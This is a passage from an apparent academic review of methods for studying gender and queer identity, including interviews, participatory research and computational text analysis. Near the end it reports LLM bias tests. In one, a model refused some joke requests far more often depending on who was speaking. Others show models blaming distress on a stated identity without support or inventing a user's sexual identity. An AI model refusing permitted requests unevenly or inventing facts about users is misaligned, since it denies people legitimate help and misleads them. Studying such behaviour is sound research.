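The most direct comparison of the two approaches is about predicting how children fare, not about identity. The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American children born around 2000 in 20 large cities. Researchers surveyed the families in five rounds between birth and age 9, and again at 15. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at 15, including school grades. To train their models, they had 12,942 pieces of information about each family and the age-15 grades of 2,121 children.

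The predictions were poor. The best entry for grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*.

The researchers used the best algorithm's errors to choose whom to interview, deliberately including many children whose grades were much higher or lower than predicted and some whose grades it had predicted about right. They chose children from three cities with low, middle and high predicted grades, and excluded everyone in the training data. A team of 16 carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, a number set by the budget. Two researchers attended each interview. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades, and so could not steer the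 family towards explaining them. The second researcher, who knew the grades, asked follow-up questions at the end.

| Child | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term doing online school in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better one |
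| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

The cases illustrate different gaps in the data. Charles moved to the basement after the last survey used for the predictions, so no question at age 9 could have covered it. Bella was a cheerful child whose father died unexpectedly, also after that survey, and who later dropped out of school. Lola's helpers were already there when she was small, but the survey had not recorded them. Hennessey had answered a question about how close she felt to her mother, but the most negative option was "not very close", so an algorithm could not distinguish her from a child with a mildly distant mother.

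Lundberg and colleagues connect these stories to a standard result in statistics. Suppose four children have identical survey answers, but two end up with a grade average of 2.0 and two with 4.0. An algorithm has to predict the same grade average for all four. Its best prediction is 3.0, which is wrong by 1 point for every child, so the average squared error is 1. Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error because no algorithm can remove it without different information. If the algorithm predicts 2.5 instead, the average squared error rises to 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which comes from failing to find the right average for children with those answers.

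Prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Asking more questions can reduce the irreducible error but can also increase the learning error. Even if all 12,942 pieces of information were yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 and the model used them only singly and in pairs, it would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Surveying more children would reduce the learning error, but no one would have learned about Charles's basement that way.

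The interviews did not reveal a short list of questions that the survey should have asked. This is probably the most useful finding, because it suggests that slightly better data would not have fixed the predictions. However, it is a judgement based on only 40 families, and nobody tested it by adding new questions and predicting again.

The stories also cannot prove what caused an outcome. Many children lose a parent and keep up their grades, so her father's death is only a plausible cause in Bella's case. Interviews with 40 families also cannot show how much of the total error came from later events and how much from coarse questions. Lundberg and colleagues write only that such events "may have caused" the differences. Still, they learned from the competition how badly the predictions failed and which families to visit, and the interviews gave them evidence about the reasons, which they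 would otherwise have had to guess.

### What thirty interviews can show

Suppose 10% of a group have had a certain experience, and a researcher interviews 30 members at random. Each has a 0.9 chance of not having had it, so the chance that none of the 30 has is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. The researcher therefore has about a 96% chance of meeting at least one person who has. In general, if a share *p* of the group has had the experience and the researcher interviews *n* people, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

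| Share with the experience | 12 interviews | 30 interviews | 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 11% | 26% | 63% |

Thirty interviews will probably turn up any fairly common experience, but they will miss most rare ones. To have a 95% chance of meeting someone with an experience that 1% of people share, she would need about 300 interviews. The table also shows that saturation can prove little, because after eleven random interviews there is still a 31% chance of not having met anyone with an experience that one person in ten shares.

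An interviewer who meets such a person learns of the experience only if the person mentions it. If only half of them would, the chance of hearing about it falls from 96% to 79%.

Thirty interviews are too few to measure rates well. If 3 of the 30 people describe an experience, the 95% confidence interval for its share in the whole group runs from about 2% to 27%. Rasmussen and colleagues criticise research on gender in science for relying too heavily on quantitative methods, and this criticism is reasonable for questions about what people experience. But 30 interviews could not establish whether women publish less than men.

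Purposive sampling makes a researcher much more likely to meet people whose experience is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 40 were nonbinary. If the researcher picked 30 of the 1,000 at random, she would meet about one nonbinary person on average, and 29% of the time she would meet none. Suppose one in ten of the nonbinary people, or four in total, find silence at work restful, as Andrea does. A random 30 from the whole group would include at least one of these four only 11% of the time. If she instead picked 30 of the 40 nonbinary people at random, she would leave out only ten, so she would almost certainly meet at least one of the four.

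However, the interviewer cannot make claims about the whole group. Lundberg and colleagues chose many of their 40 families because the algorithm had failed on them, so they could not have used those families to estimate how often it failed. The formula also assumes that interviewees are selected at random, but few interviewers have a list of nonbinary employees to select from. If she finds all 30 through one support group, they may be so similar that she learns less than the table suggests.

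### What people say, and who agrees to talk

An interviewer can affect the answers without meaning to. In Wang and colleagues' early trials, participants chatted freely with the prototype, and race hardly came up. The researchers then gave them opening questions adapted from the questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness, which produced much more discussion of race. That was reasonable because they wanted to know what people thought about race, but it means the interviews can't show how often users think about a companion's race when nobody asks. The early trials suggest that they may not think about it often.

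People may also tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear, or hide what might embarrass them. Andrea might be franker with a nonbinary interviewer, or might leave more unsaid because the interviewer seems to know it already. Lundberg and colleagues kept their lead interviewer from knowing the outcome, which prevents the interviewer from steering answers to fit it. This would not stop people from reacting to the interviewer's gender, but a team can look for such reactions by using several interviewers and comparing what they hear. In focus groups, people may go along with each other, a risk that Gadiraju and colleagues tried to limit by keeping their groups to about three people.

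Even honest people can be wrong about themselves. Andrea may say that correcting clients would waste time when her real reason is fear, or she may remember one bad phone call as several. The interviewer can ask about particular occasions instead of general reasons, and in a case study she can compare the answers with emails or colleagues' accounts. These checks can't settle some questions. A manager who claims to treat every applicant alike may sincerely believe it even if it isn't true, so an experiment with different names on the same CV would be better evidence.

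This objection is weaker for questions about identity itself. When a researcher wants to know how Andrea identifies, Andrea's answer is direct evidence. Mistaken beliefs can also be evidence. If Andrea wrongly thinks that clients would leave, that belief still helps explain Andrea's silence, but it would be a mistake to report it as a fact about the clients.

The people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Gaba and colleagues could not find enough nonbinary participants through university emails, Slack and X, so they recruited three through a commercial website. Hamidi and colleagues recruited through Facebook groups and community centres, which would have missed transgender people who avoid both. Only one of Gadiraju and colleagues' 56 participants identified as non-verbal, and a group discussion by video call can be difficult for someone who doesn't speak. Payment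 can help people take part when they could not otherwise spare the time. Gadiraju and colleagues paid $450 for about three hours, while Wang and colleagues paid $20 for one.

Other methods miss people, as interviews do. Only about 14% of the authors whom Lockhart and colleagues emailed answered their survey, and a collection of public posts leaves out everyone who never posts. But a researcher studying silence still has a problem, because the people she most needs to hear from are the least likely to answer an advertisement for nonbinary employees. She could promise anonymity, offer to interview by text message and ask participants to pass on her invitation privately. She could also ask participants whether they would once have refused to talk to her, and what changed.

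## What do participatory methods add, and when do they fail?

In an interview, people can object to the researcher's categories, but she still decides what to study and what to do about the objection. In participatory research, which is rare in NLP work on queer people, she shares some of those decisions with participants. "Participatory" covers both projects that a community runs and those in which volunteers check a few labels.

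### Being studied, being consulted and sharing decisions

Suppose Andrea's employer, the insurance company in Munich, is planning software that uses a new customer's first name to guess whether to address them as "Herr" or "Frau". A researcher could involve customers in three ways.

| Customers' role | What the researcher does | What the customers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | Compares the software's guesses with customers' answers to a survey | Nothing directly |
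| Consulted | Asks some customers which titles the software should offer, then decides | The list of titles, if she takes their advice |
| Sharing decisions | Works out with customers how the company should address people | The plan itself. They might choose letters that begin with "Guten Tag" and the full name, which require no guess |

The best-known version of this scale is Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969). *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) explains that Arnstein's main concern was power. If the people in charge keep all of it, they can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. But a higher rung is not always better for the participants. Someone with two jobs may prefer a ten-minute survey to a seat on a committee.

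Participatory action research aims to share decisions with participants throughout a project, and to improve their lives as well as produce knowledge. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as alternating between action and reflection. During the action phases, researchers and participants get to know each other and work together through discussion, storytelling or making things. During the reflection phases, they examine the research itself, including its design, ethics and, towards the end, how well the collaboration has worked. The groups involved may want incompatible things, and negotiating between them is part of the method.

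### Deciding what software should do

Gromann and colleagues turned to this method after they had started trying to build software to translate texts into German that does not treat everyone as a man or a woman. They had no training data and did not know which kind of German to aim for. Google Translate and DeepL translated "Did someone leave their books here?" as a question about "his" books. German speakers have proposed many alternatives. Some, such as "Leser:innen" for "readers", try to include every gender, while others, such as "Lesens", leave gender out.

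In autumn 2021 the team held a three-day workshop in Vienna for ten translators, six experts in machine translation and five queer and nonbinary people. Several of the 21 belonged to more than one of these groups. They listed problems, imagined an ideal world and rewrote profiles of characters such as Pippi Longstocking. The Little Mermaid showed why the task is hard for software. A program that looks only for gendered grammar could easily miss that the word "mermaid" is itself gendered.

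The participants gave up on finding one correct form. When 20 of them voted, half preferred wording that includes every gender and half wording that leaves gender out. Translators and technologists wanted standards, which would make texts more consistent and software easier to train, but the queer and nonbinary participants wanted room for people to differ and for the language to keep changing. The group concluded that a translation program should let users choose a form and, where possible, suggest one that suits the context.

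They also required that a translation not out anyone, which an engineer might not have thought of. A form that marks Andrea as nonbinary would be accurate, but in a letter to a client it would reveal what Andrea has chosen not to say.

The workshop therefore changed the software's specification. It also led to work on readability and on collecting sample texts, but not to a new translation system.

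### Supplying and checking data

In other NLP projects, participants supply or check data and researchers decide the rest. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. The researchers took 182 phrases from the answers and inserted them into template sentences to make 45,540 sentence pairs, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A language model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the sentence about queer people the higher probability. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and the 20 models they tested averaged 66.5.

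The respondents decided what counted as harm, and their answers made WinoQueer more specific than some earlier tests, which had treated queer people as a single group. WinoQueer has separate stereotypes for nine identities, and the average score was highest for asexual people, at about 76. However, the researchers chose the templates, sorted the identities and decided to test sentence probabilities. The respondents were mostly American, and older people and several ethnic minorities were under-represented.

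Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, once on news articles about queer issues and once on tweets found through hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights.

| Models | Average score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| After training on news | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The researchers conclude that direct input from the community is valuable because the tweets lowered the scores more. The evidence for this is weak. Half of the models trained on tweets ended up below 50, meaning they more often attached the stereotypes to people who are straight or not transgender. The tweets brought scores only slightly closer to 50 than the news did. Anyone can use those hashtags, so the researchers could not be sure that the writers were queer. The writers also had not agreed to take part, and Birhane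 and colleagues argue that participating requires knowing that you are doing so.

The community had less influence on *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), a data set of queer slang. The researchers took terms from existing glossaries and searched for them in film and television subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts. A language model filtered the sentences, and the researchers labelled a selection of the rest, keeping 3,405 for the public version. Then 33 volunteers used the researchers' guidelines to label 20 sentences each, covering 12% of the data. Their agreement with the main annotator, on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 on whether a word had its slang meaning, 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful, and only 0.22 on whether the writer belonged to the group mentioned.

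The volunteers provided a useful check on whether the researchers had understood the slang. Their check also matters in practice, because two programs for detecting toxic language flagged 8% and 31% of the harmless sentences. But the volunteers joined after the researchers had chosen the terms, sources and questions, so they could correct only the labels.

Veloso and colleagues also found that, among small models trained on 25 different collections of text, those with better scores on WinoQueer, a test for stereotypes, tended to handle queer slang worse. The correlation was weak and may be due to chance. Still, a model that avoids the stereotypes one group of respondents described will not necessarily understand how other queer people talk.

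### When a culturally suitable method is too revealing

Most Indigenous people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, which combines features of English and ancestral languages. Researchers often record it through yarning, which is group storytelling and conversation. Direct questions can seem awkward or offensive to Indigenous people, and some will agree with a non-Indigenous questioner even if they have not fully understood the question. An ordinary interview could therefore produce misleading answers.

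*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition. Two of the researchers, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, who is Indigenous, had used yarning in earlier work, in which people told stories about dispossession, trauma and suicide. Those recordings remain closed to outsiders. The two researchers ruled out unstructured yarning for the new project because Google would use the recordings and the team expected to make them openly available.

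Yarning suited the speakers' culture, but its openness made it unsuitable for collecting data for a technology company. An Indigenous-owned company instead designed conversation prompts on safer topics. Participants can be paid to record themselves at home, and an Indigenous team will delete sensitive material before sharing anything. A committee of Aboriginal scholars, whom the researchers approached before securing funding, advised on the plans.

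Indigenous partners also helped write the rules for transcription. The usual measure of accuracy counts "Blak", a spelling some Indigenous people choose deliberately, as an error if the reference transcript has "Black". The team plans to interview community members about which differences matter and to accept common variants.

Google funded the project and chose its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from fully controlling it. They also ask whether some speakers would rather switch to standard English when talking to a machine. The project was still under way when they described it, so they could not show that participation had improved speech recognition.

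### Criticism of participation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents exploitative participation as a benefit to the participants. They point out that many people already do unpaid work for machine learning systems, often without knowing it. For example, someone who picks out traffic lights in a grid of photographs to prove they are human may also be labelling data. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask participants for consent, let them opt out and pay them.

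The participants in Vienna gave up three working days, which is much more to ask than labelling 20 sentences. In *"Es geht um Respekt, nicht um Technologie"* ("It's about respect, not technology"), a fuller account of the workshop, Burtscher, Spiel and colleagues (2022) report that marginalised participants sometimes had to explain repeatedly why others should use respectful language for them. Money can compensate people for lost working days, but it doesn't make having to explain this less tiring. Burtscher and colleagues also recommend giving such participants protected spaces.

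A few participants may also end up speaking for many. The organisers in Vienna hoped for ten queer and nonbinary people and got five, and everyone at the workshop was white. The organisers do not know whether others stayed away because of distrust, cost or fear of being a token. Birhane and colleagues add that invitations usually miss the people who are worst off, such as those who read poorly, have no spare time or do not know the organisers.

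The vote in Vienna is good evidence that no single form would satisfy everyone, since even 20 people disagreed, but it is poor evidence of how many German speakers prefer each kind of wording.

Some organisations ask for advice after they have made the decision. Sloane and colleagues describe how, when cities require public workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can become performances in which the experts ignore what people tell them. Birhane and colleagues discuss a milder case, a set of group activities for documenting data sets. Participants have fixed roles and can make the documentation clearer, but they have little opportunity to ask what the data are for. Better documentation could even help someone build a more accurate system for targeting refugees.

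Taking part can also expose people who need privacy. If Andrea's employer held a workshop for nonbinary staff, anyone who saw the guest list could out Andrea. An anonymous survey like the one for WinoQueer avoids this, but the researchers cannot later ask respondents whether the finished test reflects what they meant. Veloso and colleagues protect people in another way, by leaving 121 potentially harmful sentences out of the public data set and sharing them only on request.

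These critics argue from history and from examples. They explain how participation can fail but do not measure how often it does.

### Does participation lead to better results?

Communities have produced some language resources that outsiders had not. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a network in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries work on language technology for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas and moved between roles, so the same person might supply sentences and help build a model. One Masakhane project produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to develop tools such as speech recognition.

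These are substantial results, but neither project had a comparison group that did the same work without the community, and neither did the Vienna workshop or the Australian project. Birhane and colleagues reply that many benefits, such as confidence and new skills, are gradual and hard to measure, and that the measures may be at fault. That is reasonable, but if nobody can detect the benefits, funders cannot tell good participation from participation-washing.

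Researchers could at least write down their plans in advance and report what participants changed. In Vienna, participants replaced searching for one correct translation with offering a choice of several. In Australia, Indigenous researchers and advisers changed how the team would collect speech. These changes show that participants had some influence, but they don't prove that the software will be better.

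Other researchers are trying to improve participatory methods. *Participatory AI* (2025) adapts the principles of participatory design, which began with Scandinavian workers in the 1970s, to make AI answerable to the communities it affects. Its framework draws on theory and about two years of practical work with AI. The framework can help researchers plan a project, but they would still need to test whether following it improves projects.

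### Refusal

Some people do not want to be categorized, even with better categories, and may leave a form blank or stay away from the study. Others accept the technology but refuse to let someone else control it. The Māori community kept its recordings from companies because it did not want people with no connection to the language to shape the language's future. It insisted that any technology made with the data be built by Māori and primarily benefit them.

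Birhane and colleagues count deliberate abstention, collective refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. This recognises that people who say no may have thought carefully about the project. But it could let an organisation claim that everyone who ignored its invitation had taken part. A researcher needs some evidence of what a person's silence meant before treating it as refusal.

Weber and colleagues point out that this is one reason refusal is hard to publish in NLP. Another is that if participants persuade a team to abandon its classifier, the team has no accuracy score to report, in a field that values performance highly. Reviewers may therefore mistake the participants' decision for an unfinished project. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of rejected papers.

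Participants' refusal to be categorized is easier to publish in an interview study, such as Hamidi and colleagues' work on transgender people's objections to automatic gender recognition. A survey can also record refusal if it offers "I don't want to be put in a category" as an answer separate from a blank and asks people why they chose it. The researcher can then report how many people refused and why, instead of deleting their responses as missing data.

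### When the only offer is a better model

When the organisers in Vienna asked each group to imagine an ideal world, the translators and technologists wanted guidelines, standards and perhaps a helpline, while the queer and nonbinary participants wanted respect and "just to be able to exist". The participants agreed that new word forms would not be enough if people kept their old ideas about gender. A translation program with more options might still help a little.

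Participation can therefore serve solutionism. If a team has already decided to build a model, people who would prefer no model can only help improve it, and their involvement makes the project look more legitimate. In Munich, customers asked only about titles would probably give the company a longer list, without being asked whether a letter needs a title at all.

Queer in AI, which surveys its own community, shows what people may choose when they set the agenda themselves. It had about 870 members when its organisers described its work in *Queer In AI*. It abolished its president and officer roles after two years, partly because no small group could represent all queer people. For a similar reason, it refused to approve the safety measures for a 2022 NLP conference in Abu Dhabi.

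Much of what its members chose to do involved no AI. They gave 160 people a total of about $128,000 towards the cost of applying to graduate school. Of the 46 recipients who answered a survey, 40% said the money had saved them from skipping groceries or bills. Members also helped persuade conferences and publishers to let transgender authors change their names on old papers. They wrote a guide to making conferences more welcoming, but the organisers admit that few conferences have adopted it.

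Other researchers often keep citing an author's old name after a publisher has corrected it, so Queer in AI wrote a program that compares a paper's references with online databases and flags names that don't match. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs many of the main NLP conferences, has built the program into its system for preparing papers for publication.

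## Which questions about identity do computational methods answer better?

Queer in AI's program for finding outdated names does a job that suits a computer. It applies one rule to more reference lists than volunteers could read, and the rule doesn't depend on what a name means to its owner. Computers also suit some research questions about identity that interviews answer badly or not at all. Software can count how often people use a word over many years, find habits that speakers don't notice in themselves, and test how a language model replies to thousands of versions of one request.

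NLP has the advantage when a researcher wants to count features of the language. Estimating rates takes more care, because counting texts is not the same as counting people.

### Words that change over the years

A woman who mentions "my wife" at work tells her colleagues something about her sexuality that "my partner" would not. In *Using Sociolinguistic Variables to Reveal Changing Attitudes Towards Sexuality and Gender*, CH-Wang and Jurgens (2021) studied how Americans chose between such words in 73 million tweets from 2011 to 2019 and 14 million Reddit comments from 2013 to 2019. They counted a word only when it came directly after a possessive such as "my" or "her", which excludes phrases like "my business partner". They then compared how likely each word was in different periods and communities.

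The rise in "partner" and "spouse" that Weber and colleagues mention appeared on both Reddit and Twitter, although most people still used gendered words. For "partner", the correlation between use and time was 0.95 on Reddit and 0.90 on Twitter, where 1 would mean a perfectly straight-line rise. These correlations measure how steady the rise was, not how large it was.

CH-Wang and Jurgens compared Reddit communities to find out whose language was changing. In four communities on dating and relationships, people increasingly used gender-neutral words when writing about their own relationships (a correlation of 0.98). LGBT+ communities showed no significant trend. The researchers concluded that heterosexual people were adopting the words, though they acknowledge that same-sex couples also post in the dating communities. If more of these couples had joined, "my partner" would have become more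 common there even if no straight person wrote differently. The researchers argue that either explanation would be a sign of growing acceptance. That may be true, but an increase in same-sex couples would not support their conclusion about heterosexual people.

Interviews alone would have missed the trend, because someone asked in 2019 how often they wrote "my partner" in 2013 could only guess. They would probably also have missed a shift in how people used "dude", which few speakers could have described to an interviewer. Earlier research had found that women sometimes call each other "dude", which suggested that the word might be losing its gender. CH-Wang and Jurgens trained separate word embeddings on each year's Reddit comments, measured how close "dude" was to male and female words, and found that it moved closer to the male ones. This doesn't prove that people stopped calling women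 "dude", because embeddings reflect the contexts in which a word appears.

Another part of the study is much weaker. To test whether legalising same-sex marriage changed people's words, CH-Wang and Jurgens compared 6.7 million tweets from 30 states in the year before and the year after each state's law. Suppose "my wife" rises by 4 uses per thousand in a state with a new law and by 1 in states without one. This method attributes the difference of 3 to the law, assuming that the states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. "Wife" rose most after the laws, and "partner" did not rise. CH-Wang and Jurgens took this to mean that LGBT+ couples had become more likely to use the traditional words. They said this contradicted *Same-Sex Marriage and Language Appropriation Practices of Lesbians* (DiGregorio, 2018), which used interviews with 20 lesbians and found that access to legal marriage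 did not determine whether they adopted those words.

The tweet count does not contradict those interviews, because the tweets came from everyone in the state who used the words, and straight men presumably wrote most of the ones about wives. DiGregorio (2019), in *Language Appropriation Practices of Gay Men after the Legalization of Same-Sex Marriage*, then interviewed 28 gay men and found that legal marriage did make it easier for many of them to use its language unapologetically. The 48 interviews were more informative on this question than the 6.7 million tweets, because a statewide count that doesn't identify lesbians or gay men cannot reveal a difference between them.

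### Styles that an average hides

In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) first used an ordinary two-way classifier, then used other software to show patterns it had hidden. They collected 9.2 million tweets that 14,464 Americans wrote in the first half of 2011, and assigned each person a gender based on their first name, which introduces some errors. The classifier, which used counts of 10,000 common words, matched these labels 88% of the time. On average, women used more emoticons and abbreviations, while men swore more and named more people, teams and products.

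The researchers then ignored gender and had software sort the users into 20 groups by the words they used. The software assigns everyone to a random group, calculates each group's average word use, moves each person to the group with the closest average, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Of the 17 groups with at least 100 members, 14 were at least 60% men or at least 60% women. The table gives rates per 100 words for three of them; the descriptions are based on each group's most distinctive words.

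| Users | Dictionary words | Emoticons and abbreviations | Taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 74.2 | 4.3 | 0.47 |
| All men | 74.9 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Blogs and recipes (90% women) | 75.6 | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| Features of African-American English (74% men) | 69.0 | 6.0 | 2.32 |
| Software development (85% men) | 77.7 | 1.5 | 0.34 |

The mostly female group that wrote about blogs and recipes used more dictionary words than men did overall. One mostly male group used more emoticons and abbreviations than women did overall, and another, which wrote about software, swore less than women did. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have reported that men swear more and missed the software group's difference.

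People whose gender the classifier got wrong tended to have a smaller share of regular Twitter contacts of their own gender. On average, 58% of women's regular contacts were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most female, and 40% for the tenth it rated least female. The pattern for men was similar. Bamman and colleagues infer that people adapt their language to their audience. An engineer who treated the misclassified cases as noise would have missed this finding.

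Mislabelling could account for some of this, because a man with a name more common among women would look like a woman who writes like a man and has male friends. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since the typical user had a name that belongs to one gender 99.6% of the time. The groups don't depend on names, but the percentages of men and women in them do. The study had no label for nonbinary people, so its findings don't cover them.

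Fieldwork had already found several gendered styles. Bamman and colleagues cite research in a school where boys generally spoke less standard English than girls, but the least standard speakers were a group of rebellious girls. Fieldwork alone would have missed the evidence from thousands of people that some styles reverse the averages, and the link between the classifier's mistakes and people's contacts. People also couldn't have told an interviewer how many dictionary words they use per hundred.

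### How a model responds to a stated identity

Computational methods have their clearest advantage in studies of language models, such as Hafner and colleagues' test of whether models equate gender with sex. A researcher who asks a chatbot whether it is prejudiced must check its answer like any other output.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and some older or smaller ones, on 1,307 social media posts. Of these, 1,154 expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the rest described milder distress. None mentioned the writer's sexuality, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status. The researchers made 16 versions of each post, leaving one unchanged and adding an opening sentence to each of the others, such as "I'm gay", "I'm straight" or a statement of the writer's occupation. Each model answered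 every version under two sets of instructions, giving 41,824 replies. Since the rest of the post stayed the same, a consistent difference between the replies can be traced to the added sentence.

On the posts about suicide, the models' safety behaviour, such as recognising the risk and mentioning crisis services, differed little between identities. However, several models more often blamed the writer's distress on prejudice or similar hardship when the added identity was marginalised, although nothing in the post supported this. The replies were otherwise sympathetic, so a test only for hostility or missing safety advice would not have detected the problem.

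*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a smaller test with 50 questions about mental health. Unnecessary attention to identity appeared in nine answers when the person had stated an LGBTQIA+ identity, and in at most one when they had stated none. In one case, a person who had mentioned no identity asked about medication and hearing voices, and the model made up a sexual identity for them and wrote about that instead.

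One weakness of Goel and colleagues' design is that someone who opens a message with "I'm gay" may well do so because they think it matters, and a human reader might make the same connection as the models. Comparing it with "I'm straight" doesn't fully solve this, because hardly anyone opens a message that way. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the replies, so the results also depend on its judgement of what each post supports.

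User interviews alone would not have revealed the difference, because a gay man sees only the reply he gets, not the one he would have got as a straight man. Interviews would still be a good next step, since the test cannot show whether gay users find such replies presumptuous or comforting.

Repeating a prompt can reveal other habits that a reader would not notice in a single conversation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) collected 201 stories from Claude for each of several openings. Without a cue, Claude nearly always produced a female nurse, usually named Sarah, in a heterosexual relationship, and the average score for same-sex relationships was zero. Only the opening "his partner" changed this substantially.

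A precise measurement of how a model treats different people can leave open whether that treatment is fair. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models, now mostly superseded, to write jokes from one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused requests for a wealthy person's jokes about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points. Kim and colleagues count such gaps as unfair because the model treats the same request differently depending on who is speaking. But collecting more jokes would not settle whether the gaps are unfair, because many people think it is worse to mock someone with less power, and on that view a model with no gap would need fixing.

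### Computing and social change

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) describe four modest ways computing research can support wider change, each with its own risk. They reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself.

| Role | What computing contributes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | It measures a problem | People improve the measurement instead of solving the problem |
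| Formalizer | It makes people state exactly what they mean | The available data determine the definition |
| Rebuttal | It shows what technology cannot do | Others take this as a request for better technology |
| Synecdoche (a part that stands for the whole) | It draws attention to an old problem through its technical side | The attention stays on the technology |

The test of replies to people in distress is a diagnostic, and using it as a training target would be risky. A developer could improve a model's score by training it never to mention identity, and the model would then fail a user whose distress does come from homophobia.

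Abebe and colleagues discuss formalizing mainly in relation to public decisions. For example, a government that subsidises poor households could try to keep as many as possible out of hardship, or to protect the one at greatest risk. These goals sound alike but can rank the households in opposite orders, so a programmer has to choose between them. Formalizing can also help research on identity by making such choices explicit. CH-Wang and Jurgens had to list the communities they treated as heterosexual, so a critic can object to a particular one. Their study could still misclassify people, because it used membership of a community as a proxy for sexuality.

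Bamman and colleagues show that a classifier can be accurate and still describe poorly how men and women write. An engineer could misread this as advice on building a better classifier. Abebe and colleagues give a more consequential example. Computing experts told US immigration authorities that no computational method could reliably assess whether a visa applicant would contribute to society, and the authorities later dropped their plan to automate the assessment.

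On synecdoche, Goel and colleagues took the phrase "compassionate othering" from research on medical students, who had explained a refugee patient's circumstances through stories about migration. The habit is therefore older than chatbots. Testing chatbots may draw more attention to the habit than the research on medical students did, or may lead people to think that only chatbots have it.

The four roles fit these examples reasonably well, but they describe what research could contribute rather than what it has achieved. Abebe and colleagues argue from selected cases and admit that measuring homelessness well has not created the will to end it.

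### Which method goes first?

Abebe and colleagues want researchers to combine computing with other methods. They consider ethnography essential for understanding how organisations and technical systems affect each other. When a study combines methods, their order determines what each can contribute.

Interviews done first can supply the categories for the count. A researcher might learn from people like Andrea that silence can be restful, then add that reason to a survey of 2,000 nonbinary employees. CH-Wang and Jurgens followed this order using other people's fieldwork. A small observational study had found that gay and lesbian couples preferred words such as "husband" to "partner", and the Reddit comments showed the same preference across LGBT+ communities. But the count will leave out any category that the interviews missed.

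Researchers can run the computation first and use its results to choose cases for closer study. Lundberg and colleagues did this when they picked families whose children's grades the algorithm had predicted badly. Bamman and colleagues recommend their groups for close reading, and the 1,242 men in mostly female groups would be a good place to start. Their tweets might show whether they were food bloggers, fathers at home with small children, or women whom the name rule had mislabelled. However, choosing cases from tweets leaves out people who don't post.

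### Computational grounded theory

Grounded theory, which sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, is a way of building an explanation from coded interviews or texts instead of testing one chosen in advance. Nelson (2020), in *Computational Grounded Theory*, adds software to it in three steps: finding patterns, reading, and checking. She demonstrates these steps on about a million words written by four women's organisations. Two were active in the early twentieth century and two in the 1960s and 1970s, with one from Chicago and one from New York in each period.

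The first step reduces the texts to lists of words. One technique subtracts a word's share of one text from its share of another. In an invented example, "suffrage" makes up 6.7% of one text and 0.7% of the other, a difference of 6 points, so it is distinctive. "About" makes up 13.3% and 12.7%, so it is common but doesn't help tell the texts apart. Nelson also used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. The researcher has to choose the number of topics. Nelson settled on 40 because the model combined car maintenance with gonorrhoea when she used 20, and split one organisation's classes into three topics when she used 50. The resulting lists for New York were full of abstract words such as "history" and "liberation", while those for Chicago had concrete ones such as "hospital" and "school". She had not noticed this contrast when she read the texts sentence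 by sentence.

In the second step, the topic model ranked the documents for each topic by how much of their text was about it, and Nelson read the top ten for each of the 12 main topics. The Chicago organisations wrote about services such as public baths and pregnancy tests. The New York organisations drew general conclusions about society from individual women's experiences. This reading also suggested that Chicago's texts named more organisations and New York's named more individuals.

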